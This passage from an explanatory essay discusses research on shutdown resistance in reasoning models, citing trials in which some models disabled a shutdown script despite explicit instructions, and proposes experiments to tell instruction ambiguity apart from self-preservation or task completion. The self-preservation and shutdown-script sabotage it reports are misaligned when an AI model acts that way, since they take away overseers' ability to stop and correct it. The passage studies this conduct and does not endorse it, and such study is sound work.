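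Clarification did not work as well for every model. Palisade Research had tried increasingly explicit prompts in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, and the clearer ones reduced resistance to shutdown. But OpenAI's reasoning models often still disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt said to prioritise allowing shutdown over any other instruction. Ambiguity about priority is a poor explanation for those runs.

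*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. How often models resisted shutdown varied greatly between models and also depended on how clear and strong the instruction to allow shutdown was. To the researchers' surprise, models obeyed this instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, which usually contains a developer's general instructions, than when it was in the user's message. The position of an instruction may affect how much weight a model gives it, even if the model understands it equally well in both places.

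Clarifying an instruction has the same drawback as enlarging the cheese. A sentence that gives shutdown priority removes an ambiguity, but it also makes the instruction more forceful. A commenter on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* thought a different explanation fitted the results better. The model might represent avoiding shutdown as helpful for many goals, but not strongly enough to override an explicit instruction. This explanation also predicts that resistance will disappear when the prompt is clear.

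An experimenter could separate clarity from force by using one prompt that calmly states which instruction takes priority and another that stresses the shutdown instruction without ranking it. If only the calm ranking increased compliance, misreading would be the more likely cause. In a separate conversation, the experimenter could also ask the model which instruction takes priority under the original wording. A model that consistently answers correctly has probably not misread the prompt, though it may not use that understanding when it acts.

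Even if misreading is not the cause, the competing goal could be finishing the assigned task rather than self-preservation. The experimenter could test this by announcing the shutdown after the model has finished all its work. A model that interfered only to complete its task should then stop interfering, while one that interfered to preserve itself should continue.
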